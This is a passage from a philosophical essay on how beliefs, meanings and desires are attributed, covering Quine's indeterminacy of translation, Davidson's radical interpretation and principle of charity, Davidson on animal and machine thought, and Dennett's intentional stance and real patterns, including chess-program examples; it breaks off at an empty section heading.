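Callaway (2003), in *The Esoteric Quine?*, objects that such reinterpretations are always mathematically possible, so their existence doesn't count against the interpretation we already have. This seems right about the permutation taken alone. The permutation proves that the truth values of sentences don't fix what words refer to. To conclude that there is no fact about what words refer to, we also have to assume that nothing else fixes their reference.

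In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine complains that readers have given his "gavagai" example too much weight. It shows only that the reference of words is open, since the sentence "Gavagai" has a good translation. His main and more controversial thesis, which does not rest on the example, is that whole sentences can have incompatible translations.

### The argument from holism

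The argument for this claim starts with physics. According to *holism*, which Quine took further than Duhem had, evidence bears on our statements about the world as a group rather than one by one. Since scientists can respond to a failed prediction in more than one way, as they could when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, two theories might contradict each other yet agree with every observation anyone could make.

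Quine borrows an example of two rival theories from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move, while in the other, space is a finite sphere and all bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. Measuring the bodies can't show which theory is true, because in the second theory the rulers shrink as well.

Suppose the linguist is translating the work of a foreign physicist. She can match his observation sentences with hers. But her translation of his theoretical sentences depends on analytical hypotheses, which she tests mainly by checking whether the right observation sentences follow. If theories A and B have the same observable consequences, she can't use this test to determine which he believes.

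Sometimes one translation will be much simpler than the other, but Quine describes a case in which both need some roundabout phrasing, at different points, and work about equally well. Showing the physicist new data won't help decide between the translations, because A and B fit all possible data. Questioning him won't either, because he will answer in his own language and she can translate his answers both ways.

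How much indeterminacy follows depends on how much of physics the evidence leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine thought the problem extends to ordinary talk about ordinary bodies, but he didn't try to prove this in the 1970 paper.

The case for indeterminacy rests far more on argument than on examples. Quine had no real example and did not expect one, since nobody is likely to translate the same unknown language from scratch twice. In an artificial example from the philosopher Gerald Massey, the translator replaces every sentence with its opposite and assumes that people are *denying* the sentences they volunteer. This manual conflicts with the ordinary one on every sentence, but Quine thought the reversal gratuitous. He found another artificial example, based on measurement in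 unusual geometries, more plausible.

### From underdetermination to indeterminacy

The argument so far leaves open that the physicist really believes A, even though no observer could find this out. That would be underdetermination, and an objection associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky is that Quine has shown nothing more. Every science goes beyond its evidence, and physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about particles, so linguists should be equally free to say that one of two translations is true.

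Quine replies that the indeterminacy of translation is *additional* to the underdetermination of physics. If we adopt theory A as our own physics, we settle what we take the physical facts to be, including those about the foreigner. Even then, we can translate him as believing A or as believing B.

This reply relies on Quine's physicalism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, either the physical facts determine the facts about a subject or there are no facts about that subject. Physical facts determine a gas's temperature, for example, because once we know the average kinetic energy of its molecules, there is nothing more to know about how hot it is. If all the physical facts together do not determine whether the foreigner believes A or B, there is no further fact for a translator to get right.

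But the physical facts include facts about his brain, and the argument so far shows only that his *behaviour* leaves the matter open. Quine answers that we should expect a physical difference behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind every distinction we can draw in our mental vocabulary. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the distinction between believing A and believing B is merely verbal. Quine needs his claim that meaning contains nothing beyond behaviour to show that. He agreed with critics that his thesis followed from his behaviourism.

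George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine treats physics and translation differently. Quine believed that a clear hypothesis about hidden parts of nature is true or false even if we can never find out which. But he took "his word refers to rabbits" to mean only that a good translation manual pairs that word with our word "rabbit", not that a hidden connection links the word to some animals. If two manuals are equally good, no further fact makes one of them right. George thinks that Quine assumed this view of reference more than he defended it.

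Quine defended his view by arguing that people learn language from public behaviour. One of his examples suggests that this is not enough. Adults teach a child to say "Ouch" by relying on winces and visible injuries, but the child goes on to say it about pains that nobody else can detect. Public training can produce a response to something private. It might also produce inner states that differ between people who believe A and people who believe B. The reply to Chomsky therefore persuades only those who already accept that such states are irrelevant to meaning.

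Darmstadter (1974) argues in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* that rival translations would eventually lead to different predictions. He assumes that we predict people's actions partly by imagining what we would do if we agreed to the same sentences. Suppose two bilinguals use different manuals to translate between English and a foreign language. When one hears the other agree to a foreign sentence, he infers that she would also agree to his English translation of it. She may not, and he will then make systematic mistakes in predicting what she does. Darmstadter expects bilinguals to settle on one manual to avoid such mistakes.

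Quine accepted that using one manual rather than another might change how people speak later, but said that both could fit their present behaviour equally well. Darmstadter partly agrees, since he allows that neither translation is the "real" one before the bilinguals settle on a manual. His argument gives a good reason to expect people to converge on one translation, but not to think that translation was correct before they converged.

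### Knowing what one means

In 1987 the philosopher John Searle applied Quine's thesis to the speaker's own words. He argued that if behaviour is all there is to meaning, there is no fact about whether he himself means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts when he says "rabbit". But Searle held that he knows he means rabbits, and he concluded that Quine's behaviourism leads to absurdity.

George imagines that Smith speaks English exactly as Quine does. Quine says we could correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits, but he insists that his own word refers to rabbits. He can't appeal to private knowledge of his intentions, because he doesn't count private intentions as evidence about reference.

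Quine answers that asking what someone's word refers to is asking how to translate it, and we don't translate our own language while we are using it. We take it at face value, so "rabbit" refers to rabbits, whatever they are. This is as trivial as saying that "Rabbits eat grass" is true if and only if rabbits eat grass. Quine can ask what his own earlier words referred to, but he has to ask in a language that he is taking at face value.

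George is right that this removes the contradiction, but it grants Searle very little. Someone who meant undetached rabbit parts by "rabbit" could also truthfully say "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits". Searle also claims to know that he means the animals rather than their parts, and Quine has to deny that there is any such thing to know. Anyone more confident of this knowledge than of Quine's behaviourism has a reason to reject the behaviourism. In Quine's favour, any attempt to say what we know produces more sentences, which a translator could also reinterpret.

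### Empathy as the translator's method

Stimulus meaning also raised a problem about comparing people. To compare the linguist's stimulations with the villager's, Quine had to suppose that both received the same ones, but two people share no nerve endings and their nerves may be arranged differently. His former student Donald Davidson suggested comparing shared causes instead, such as the rabbit. Quine rejected this, and in *Pursuit of Truth* he stopped comparing stimulations between people. There, the linguist instead notices that the villager says "Gavagai" where she would have said "Rabbit" in his position.

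Quine calls this *empathy* and thinks parents rely on it too. When Martha teaches Tom to say "It's raining", she has to see that he has noticed the rain. So she must already understand, at least tacitly, what it is for Tom to *perceive that* it is raining. The linguist also uses empathy to interpret sentences about things she can't observe. She imagines herself in the villager's situation and asks what she would believe there and which ideas she would connect.

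This resembles re-enactment, but Quine doesn't require the villager to have a determinate thought for the linguist to match. The linguist's manual succeeds if conversation goes smoothly, if she can often predict how the villagers will react, and if what they tell her is coherent and plausible. He therefore calls manuals better or worse "rather than flatly right and wrong". He also says she is bound to impose about as much as she discovers. Paul Roth later used this conclusion against the human sciences.

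The new standard, smooth conversation, avoids a problem that George finds in the old one, which relied on people's assents and dissents. The problem is to say what makes an utterance an assent. It can't be the speaker's private agreement, because Quine wants public data. Repeating people's remarks back to them helps the linguist find assent but doesn't define it. Defining assent as whatever a correct manual translates as "yes" would be circular, since Quine used assent to define a correct manual. Smooth conversation doesn't depend on assent in this way, but it is vague, and George points out that Quine never explains why we should expect several manuals to produce it equally well.

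Baghramian (2016), in *Quine, Naturalised Meaning and Empathy*, argues that empathy also conflicts with Quine's *naturalism*, his view that philosophy is continuous with natural science. She distinguishes two kinds of empathy. The lower kind is automatic, as when seeing a disgusted face produces traces of disgust in the observer. A naturalist can accept this kind because it involves no judgement about what anyone ought to feel, but it is not enough for translating complex sentences. The linguist also needs the higher kind, which involves working out what the villager believes. Baghramian argues that this requires the linguist to judge what it would be reasonable or appropriate for the villager to believe, given his circumstances and his people's customs.

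Quine accepted some norms, such as the rules of good reasoning. He compared these to engineering, which tells us what to do *if* we want a certain result, such as accurate predictions. Baghramian replies that the norms of empathy are not optional in this way, because the linguist could not begin to interpret anyone without them. Finding the brain processes behind empathy would not make its norms descriptive either, just as finding those behind moral behaviour would not turn ethics into a description of what people do.

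Quine could say that the linguist only predicts what people *do* believe, relying on the generalisation that they mostly believe sensible things. But to test this generalisation on the villagers, she would have to know what they believe, and for most of their beliefs that requires a translation. Baghramian's objection is strong here because the linguist has to treat the villagers as reasonable before she has evidence that they are. Davidson made this a condition of interpretation, whereas Quine considered it good practical advice.

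### Which differences between goals disappear

When we report what someone believes or wants, we use a sentence of our own. Quine says that a cat can believe that a mouse is in there. He means that the cat, which needs no English, is in a state in which *we* would say "A mouse is in there". If we treat wanting in the same way, two translation manuals that give different English for what a villager says he wants will also attribute different desires to him.

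Suppose the villager sets a snare and says he wants gavagai. One linguist reports that he wants a rabbit, and another that he wants undetached rabbit parts. Any snare that catches one catches the other, so the two reports predict the same behaviour.

Poincaré's theories allow a more striking difference between translations. Suppose the foreign physicist is sending a metal rod on a long journey. On one translation he wants the rod to keep its length, and on the other he wants it to shrink in step with everything around it. The rod can't do both, but in either case the same measurements would satisfy him and he would give the same instructions. If the two translations of everything else he says are equally good, on Quine's view there is no fact about which he wants.

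In most disagreements about goals, the rival interpretations predict different behaviour. A villager who wants a rabbit will react differently to being offered a goat than one who wants any kind of meat. Stopping the wages of the man at Anscombe's pump would help show whether he was a conspirator or was only doing his job. Quine's argument gives no reason to doubt that there are facts in these cases. It applies only when two complete interpretations, including all the beliefs and meanings they attribute to the agent, agree on everything the agent would do.

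Even so, in *Word and Object* Quine left reports of belief and desire out of the notation he recommended for stating scientific theories. In that notation, two names for the same thing are always interchangeable, but "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are not interchangeable in reports of what Lois Lane believes. Quine gives the example of Ralph, who suspects that a man he has seen lurking near a sensitive installation is a spy. Ralph also admires a respected citizen called Ortcutt, not knowing that he is the same man. Quine found no adequate guidelines for answering questions such as whether Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy.

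By 1992 Quine had softened a little. He accepted reports that give a belief from the believer's own point of view, because logic can treat the reported sentence as a quotation. But he still thought such reports do not connect usefully with the causal laws of natural science. Each time Tom perceives that it is raining, something happens in his brain, but these events may have little in common that a neurologist could describe, and other people's brains will differ again. We group the events by empathy, as cases in which we would say "It's raining".

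Quine was also wary of attributing beliefs without clear evidence. Callaway reports an example from Quine's 1980 lectures, the belief that the author of the *Iliad* was blind. Quine had similar reservations about explaining things by their purposes, a tendency he traced to people's experience of their own will. Medieval bestiaries explained animals' habits as moral examples set by God. Darwin later showed how natural selection could account for apparent purposes in biology.

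But Quine thought that neither daily life nor the social sciences could do without talk of what people believe and want, which has long helped us predict and explain human action. If we know that a villager wants a rabbit, we can expect him to check his snares in the morning. Someone else could make the same prediction by saying that he wants undetached rabbit parts, so the choice between the two descriptions makes no practical difference.

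## Davidson: meanings, beliefs and desires worked out together

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) studied under Quine at Harvard and later went through *Word and Object* with him in manuscript. According to Lepore and Ludwig's *Donald Davidson* (2004), he said that grasping the central idea of Quine's book changed his life. Quine's linguist has only people's behaviour and surroundings to go on. Davidson gave her the larger task of working out what speakers mean, believe and want together, because she can't settle any of these without the others. He called this *radical interpretation*.

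Davidson's interpreter also has to know what people mean, in the ordinary sense of "meaning" that Quine had hoped to replace with something more scientific. A translation manual isn't enough for this, because she could learn from it that a German sentence matches a Turkish one without understanding either.

### A theory of truth for someone else's language

People can produce endlessly many sentences, so the interpreter needs a limited set of rules that covers them all. Davidson borrowed the form of these rules from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. The rules yield, for each sentence, a statement of when it is true, such as

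"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

A few rules are enough for a small piece of German:

- "Frege" refers to Gottlob Frege, and "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A name followed by "ist weise" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing it refers to is wise.
- A name followed by "ist weiss" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing it refers to is white.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

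It follows that "Frege ist weise und Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if Frege is wise and snow is white. The interpreter can work this out even if she has never encountered the sentence before.

It is also correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if *grass is green*, because both halves are true, but this doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's answer is that the rules have to work for the whole language and fit what its speakers do. Rules that made "Schnee" refer to grass would make "Das ist Schnee" true of a lawn, and German speakers don't say that about lawns.

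### From holding true to meaning

The interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker *holds true*, and when. She can often tell that someone accepts a sentence even if she doesn't know what it means, as a tourist can when a crowd nods along to a speech.

Suppose that Greta, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true. She does so because of what the sentence means and what she believes about the weather. If the interpreter knew the meaning, she could infer the belief, and if she knew the belief, she could infer the meaning, but she knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that Greta's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly about the things that prompt them, and mostly correct. The interpreter observes that

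Greta holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near her,

and infers, as a first guess, that

"Es regnet", when Greta says it, is true if and only if it is raining near her.

The inference is reasonable only if Greta can usually tell when it's raining. The interpreter then looks for rules about individual words that would together yield many such guesses, and tests the rules on new sentences. If Greta says "Es regnet" while standing beside a garden sprinkler, perhaps she has mistaken the spray for rain, or perhaps "regnet" applies to any falling water. The interpreter can revise either the belief she attributes to Greta or the meaning she assigns to the word, and she keeps revising until further changes no longer improve the overall fit.

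### Why charity is not a kindness

The *principle of charity* guides these revisions. Davidson later divided it into two parts. *Correspondence* requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely right about the world, and *coherence* requires her to find the speaker largely consistent and reasonable. The two can conflict. Lepore and Ludwig imagine someone who aims an elephant gun at the refrigerator door before opening it. If we attribute to him the true belief that there is only food inside, aiming the gun makes no sense, so it is better to attribute a false belief to him.

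Davidson had no exact rule for such trade-offs. He suggested that agreement usually matters more about general laws than about particular cases, and more about things in plain view than about hidden things.

Interpreters must apply the principle of charity to work out what other people think, because a state counts as a particular belief only if it is suitably connected to many others. The name "charity" suggests a generous attitude that they could choose not to take, but Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, distinguishes the principle from the moral advice to view other people's opinions with sympathy. We can ignore that advice, and we can follow it only after we have largely worked out what those people think.

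Davidson gives the example of a computer that tells us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He denies that the computer knows this if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, suppose we said that Greta had beliefs about rain, but none of them had anything to do with water, clouds or getting wet. We would have no reason to call them beliefs about *rain*. People can make mistakes and act irrationally, but only if enough of their other thoughts make sense for us to identify the mistake.

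This is a good argument that an interpreter has to *take* Greta to be mostly right. Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that Greta must *be* mostly right about her surroundings, which requires the further premise that anyone with thoughts can be interpreted in this way. Kirk Ludwig points out that the public nature of language might mean that any speaker could interpret any other in any environment, or only that each speaker can be correctly interpreted by someone, somewhere. Davidson's conclusion requires the first, but the second seems enough to explain how people can communicate.

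Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, objects on different grounds that Davidson's interpreter relies on empathy, though Davidson never admits it. Davidson did reject one form of empathy. He found it unintelligible to ask what I would prefer if I were you, since the answer could be what I now prefer or what you now prefer. Similarly, it is unclear whether Davidson, if he were Mozart, would have written *The Magic Flute* or been a philosopher.

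Stueber argues that charity can't be applied mechanically. When someone praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs", we realise at once that they mean a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson says the listener replaces a "prior theory" of the speaker's words with a "passing theory". Stueber objects that this doesn't explain how the listener makes the change. He thinks we put ourselves in the speaker's position and can't imagine any reason to mean the words literally.

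Davidson could reply that he was describing what would justify an interpretation, and he says his account is not meant to show how we come to understand each other in real life. Levin's objection to Stueber also applies here, since people need some way of recognising what is relevant, but it may not be imagination. Still, Stueber is right that the principle of charity relies heavily on the interpreter's own judgement of what would be reasonable. Two careful interpreters with the same evidence might judge differently.

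### Adding desires and degrees of belief

An interpreter can learn little about what people want from the sentences they hold true. Those sentences also don't show how strongly people believe things, which the interpreter must know to find out what they treat as evidence for what. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson therefore starts from a different attitude, *preferring one sentence true* rather than another. Greta might prefer that "Ich gewinne" be true rather than "Es regnet", and an interpreter might discover this without knowing what either sentence means.

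The same difficulty arose with the man at the pump, where an observer could learn only the product of a probability and a value. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed in the 1920s how to separate the two. He first used simple choices to find a proposition that the person thought as likely as not, then used bets on it to measure how much the person valued other things. But Ramsey's method works only if the person understands the bets as the experimenter does. Davidson couldn't assume this, because meanings were among the things he wanted to discover.

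He turned to a theory by Richard Jeffrey that doesn't use bets. Write des(*s*) for how much the speaker would welcome the truth of a sentence *s*, and prob(*s*) for how likely the speaker thinks it is. A logical truth such as "It will rain or it won't" is no news to anyone, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. It covers two possibilities, rain and no rain, and its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by probability. So for any sentence *s* that might be true or false,

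prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*) = 0.

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives

prob(*s*) = −des(not-*s*) / (des(*s*) − des(not-*s*)).

Suppose *s* has a desirability of 6 and its negation −2. Then prob(*s*) is 2/8, or one quarter. If another sentence also has a desirability of 6 but its negation has −18, its probability is 18/24, or three quarters. The interpreter doesn't have these numbers at the start, but she can make the same comparison without them. If Greta would welcome the truth of two sentences equally but would find the falsity of one much worse, she must think that one more probable.

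All this requires the interpreter to know which word means "not". The equation implies that a sentence and its negation can't both be better than a logical truth, or both worse. Davidson shows that the connective "not both" produces a distinctive pattern of this kind in a speaker's preferences. An interpreter who finds a connective with that pattern can identify it as "not both", then use it to define "not", "and" and "or".

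This part of the method makes strong assumptions. The interpreter must be able to tell what Greta prefers. Her preferences must fit Jeffrey's equation, and she must prefer some sentences to others. There must also be enough sentences to compare. Greta must value any two logically equivalent sentences equally, however complicated they are, which no real person does reliably. Even then, the numbers are not quite unique, though Davidson thought this was to be expected.

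At this stage the interpreter knows how strongly Greta believes and desires the truth of each sentence, but has translated only the logical connectives. To translate the other words, she returns to the method she used for "Es regnet". She looks for the events that make Greta more or less confident of a sentence, and assumes that Greta mostly responds to them correctly. For words further from observation, she looks at which sentences raise Greta's confidence in others. For example, if a falling barometer makes Greta more confident of a sentence, that sentence may be about a coming storm.

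Charity applies to desires too. The interpreter presumes that similar causes will lead her and Greta to value similar things, though other evidence can override this presumption. Davidson thinks the interpreter has no alternative, because she must describe Greta's desires in sentences whose meaning depends on their role in her own thoughts and choices.

So the method separates beliefs from desires only by assuming that they already form a rational pattern. Davidson accepted this. He didn't claim to reduce the mind to behaviour, since preferring a sentence to be true is itself a psychological attitude.

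### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Several interpretations may still fit everything a speaker does. Davidson expected fewer than Quine did, partly because his interpreter has to find the structure of standard logic in the speaker's language. He also thought the remaining differences were harmless, like the differences between scales of measurement.

Suppose the temperature on three days is as follows.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
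|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 104 |

Tuesday's temperature is twice Monday's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" does not describe a fact that the two scales share. On both scales, the days are in the same order, and the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday is twice the rise from Monday to Tuesday (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). These relations are the facts, and we can record them with either set of numbers.

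An interpreter uses her own sentences to keep track of Greta's states, as we use numbers in measurement. Someone else might use different sentences equally well. The invariant facts are those about the overall pattern in Greta's behaviour, such as which sentences she accepts, what causes her to accept them, which she would prefer to be true, and which she treats as evidence for others.

The analogy works well for the permuted interpretation of "Flop runs", which changed what the words refer to but not which sentences are true. It is less convincing when rival interpretations differ over which sentences are true.

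Suppose Greta sees a hare and says "Das ist ein Kaninchen". One interpreter takes "Kaninchen" to mean rabbits, so Greta has made a mistake. Another takes it to mean rabbits and hares, so she hasn't. Normally we could settle this by asking her about the animal's ears or seeing whether she accepts correction. But suppose each interpreter can make up for the difference by adjusting what else they take her to mean and believe, and their complete theories fit equally well with everything Greta would ever do.

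A defender of Davidson can say that Greta's sentence is false in one language and true in another, just as "Water freezes at 32 degrees" is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that there is no fact about whether Greta made a mistake. Similarly, if she had set out to catch a *Kaninchen* and caught the hare, there would be no fact about whether she got what she wanted. The choice of temperature scale never has a comparable effect, since water that is hot enough to scald someone is hot enough on either scale.

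Such cases may be rare, and Davidson could accept this result, but doing so would concede more than the comparison with thermometers suggests. *Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison and argues that the indeterminacy of meaning depends largely on an indeterminacy in rationality itself. The case of the hare fits this argument, since the interpreters disagree about whether it is more reasonable to attribute a false belief to Greta or an unusual meaning to her word.

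### Too many starting points

Ludwig thinks the trouble begins earlier, when the interpreter matches sentences with conditions in the world. Whenever there is a rabbit in front of Greta, there is also a rabbit-shaped surface, a pattern of reflected light, and an image on her retina. Her acceptance of "Da ist ein Kaninchen" may correlate equally well with all of these. But to the interpreter, a rabbit and a pattern of light are different things, and a sentence about one doesn't mean the same as a sentence about the other. So this looks to the interpreter like underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

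Ludwig argues that the analogy with temperature does not explain how two interpretations of Greta could differ without disagreeing. Two temperature scales can do so because numbers have features that temperatures lack. For example, 0 is a special number, but we could have assigned it to almost any temperature. The interpreter could likewise suppose that her distinction between rabbits and patterns of light has no counterpart in Greta's language. But Ludwig replies that radical interpretation is supposed to work for *any* language, including the interpreter's own. If Greta spoke that language, she would have the same distinction, and the interpreter could no longer suppose otherwise.

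Rival interpretations may also differ from temperature scales in what they describe. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the same days, but Piers Rawling, as Ludwig reports his argument, sees no reason to expect rival interpretations to pick out the same states of a person. One theory might count a state as a belief when another doesn't count it as a mental state at all. Ludwig suggests that Davidson could still require that most of the beliefs each theory itself attributes be true. But beliefs would then seem more like a device for keeping track of behaviour than something the theories measure.

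Ludwig's argument depends on the interpreter's knowing what she herself means without observing her own behaviour. Quine would not have granted her this knowledge, as his reply to Searle shows, but the objection is serious for anyone who does. Ludwig's modest remedy is to let the interpreter also assume that speakers resemble her psychologically. She can then assume that rabbits, rather than patterns of light on the retina, stand out to Greta as they do to her.

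### Triangulation

A creature's response has many causes, and in his later work Davidson tried to explain which of them the creature is responding to by introducing a second creature. As Stueber explains, Davidson argued that if a creature responded to the world alone, nothing would determine whether it was responding to an object or to the stimulation of its own eyes.

Suppose instead that a child and her father both see a rabbit. Each responds to the rabbit and to the other, and the child notices that her father is responding to the rabbit. Their eyes are stimulated differently, but both chains of causes lead back to the rabbit. Davidson called this *triangulation*. It also allows for the idea of a mistake, because one of them can respond as if to a rabbit when the other does not.

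Triangulation gives a good reason to prefer the rabbit to the image on the child's retina. It does less to rule out the rabbit's surface, which both can see. Stueber doubts that a solitary thinker is impossible in principle, though he finds it plausible that humans in fact need such contact. He also sees triangulation as further evidence for his complaint about empathy, since triangulation depends on people's ability to notice what others are attending to.

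Davidson acknowledged that animals triangulate in a simple way when they respond to one another and to their surroundings. He believed that thought requires both this kind of triangulation and language.

### Animals and machines

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice and stands with its paws against the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

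Davidson doubts that dogs have thoughts partly because a dog's behaviour is too simple to distinguish between thoughts that we would count as different. Nothing a dog does shows whether it thinks of an oak as an oak, as a tree, or merely as something cats climb. Lepore and Ludwig reply that this may show only that our concepts are too fine for describing the dog's thoughts, not that it has none.

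His other argument is that to have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief. That concept requires the concepts of truth and falsity, which a creature can have only if it interprets the speech of others. Lepore and Ludwig find little support for the last step. A dog that runs to the wrong tree and then looks elsewhere has at least corrected an error, though this may not involve any *concept* of error. In *Davidson on Believers*, Adina Roskies argues that on each consistent reading of "concept of belief", the argument is unsound given evidence from developmental and comparative psychology. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

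Even if Davidson is right that the dog has no desire with a content like "that I catch the cat", it can still have a goal in the sense of an end state that its behaviour tends towards.

Machines are a different case because some produce language. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objects that the computer's words might have meaning only because a programmer gave them one, and that typed answers don't show how the computer connects its words with things in the world. The questioner would need to watch the computer respond to objects they could both observe.

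Davidson held that a machine could have thoughts only if it had a history of interacting with the world, whatever it was made of. He wrote that if he learned Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. To show why history matters, he imagined lightning striking a log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy would greet his friends and answer questions in what sounded like English, but Davidson held that it would at first have no thoughts, because it had never learned anything from dealing with the world.

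This is hard to accept, since the copy would behave just as Davidson would. It also means that he did not think someone's present behaviour and dispositions were enough to determine what they believe or want. Two agents could respond identically in every situation while only one of them had goals with any content.

In remarks about computers published in 1990, Davidson argued that a chess program can't really want to win, because wanting anything requires many other desires and beliefs, and wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is in general. A system without these, he said, can contain representations of ends and strategies but has no ends of its own. The objection that a machine knows too little has less force against current language models, which can explain what flights and Tuesdays are. It is less clear whether they have the right history. A model trained on text is causally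 connected to dogs through the people who saw them and wrote about them. But Davidson thought that the machine itself must have learned from causal interactions with the world, and he left open exactly what kind of history would be enough.

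## Explaining behaviour by goals without exact contents

Davidson thought a chess program could not really want to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should say it does, because this is the best way to predict its moves, even if nothing in the computer has the exact content "that I win". Other accounts go further and use goals to explain some creatures' behaviour without attributing any mental content to those creatures.

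### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen if a pot stays on the burner too long. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as it is meant to. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we take these steps:

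1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The interpreter starts by assuming that the agent believes the truths it has had a chance to learn, at least where they matter to it. The interpreter also assumes basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will help to satisfy them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is still right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

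A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. A player who assumes that a computer opponent wants to win can ignore the rest when predicting its next move. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Researchers have since used his idea to build numerical measures of goal-directedness.

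One objection is that the strategy works on anything. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

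The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. If Martians could predict everything we do from physics alone, it might seem that we are believers only in the eyes of less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone and still miss that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. They would see this only if they grouped the movements together as ways of ordering 500 shares.

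Dennett also thinks that language makes desires look more exact than they are. A customer who asks for baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. But people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and their words can be more specific than the desire was. Someone who orders a two-egg omelette may then insist on two eggs, although one or three would have been fine before they ordered.

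In simple systems, even what a belief is about is not fixed. A thermostat has a state we might call a belief about room temperature, but with a different sensor and switch the same device could control the water level in a tank. If we added eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs. Dennett thinks that in practice we would find only one interpretation of a rich enough system, though others would always be possible in principle.

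### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of an object, but physicists need it to describe real forces. Dennett uses pictures made of dots to explain how beliefs could be real in a similar way.

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per dot. Now suppose that printing errors have changed nine of the dots. The sender can describe the bars in a short formula and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits, and the whole message is much shorter than 900. Dennett's definition is that

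a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone can find that description.

If errors have changed half of the dots at random, mentioning the bars no longer shortens the message.

Dennett applies this to desires using John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are each on or off. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. A large enough arrangement of squares could do anything a computer can, including play chess. To predict its next chess move, an observer could apply the rule to a few trillion squares over a few hundred thousand ticks, or could ask which move would be best for White.

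An observer can see every square on this grid and knows its only law, so nothing is hidden. If the arrangement wants to win, then, that desire is a pattern in how the squares change, not something extra behind them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires succeeds because the brain contains sentence-like structures with the right contents. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern need not come from an equally orderly process. For example, the design of birds' wings follows the principles of aerodynamics, even though birds contain no statement of those principles.

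### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett once heard a chess programmer complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could expect to chase that queen around the board, yet nothing in the program explicitly represented getting the queen out early as a goal. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. Suppose a program considers its least valuable pieces first, moves on to more valuable ones only if it finds no good move, and gives high scores to aggressive moves. Early in the game the lesser pieces have few aggressive moves, so the program soon considers the queen.

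Cummins denies that such a program *thinks* it should bring out its queen. He would deny it even if the program contained an instruction to do so, because following a rule is different from believing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't believe that it should. The program does represent where the pieces are, and it uses this information to choose its moves. Cummins thinks a belief has to be available for reasoning, as this information is, and open to revision in light of evidence.

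Dennett doesn't require this of beliefs, so he need not accept the objection. But Cummins's details suggest an interpretation of the program that is better by Dennett's standard, because it predicts the program's moves better. If an opponent gave the program the chance to make an aggressive pawn move, it would leave its queen on its starting square. "It wants to attack" predicts this, and "it wants its queen out early" does not. Bringing the queen out early is a side effect of attacking, just as the deaths were a side effect of pumping for the man who had never heard of the poison.

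### When two interpretations tie

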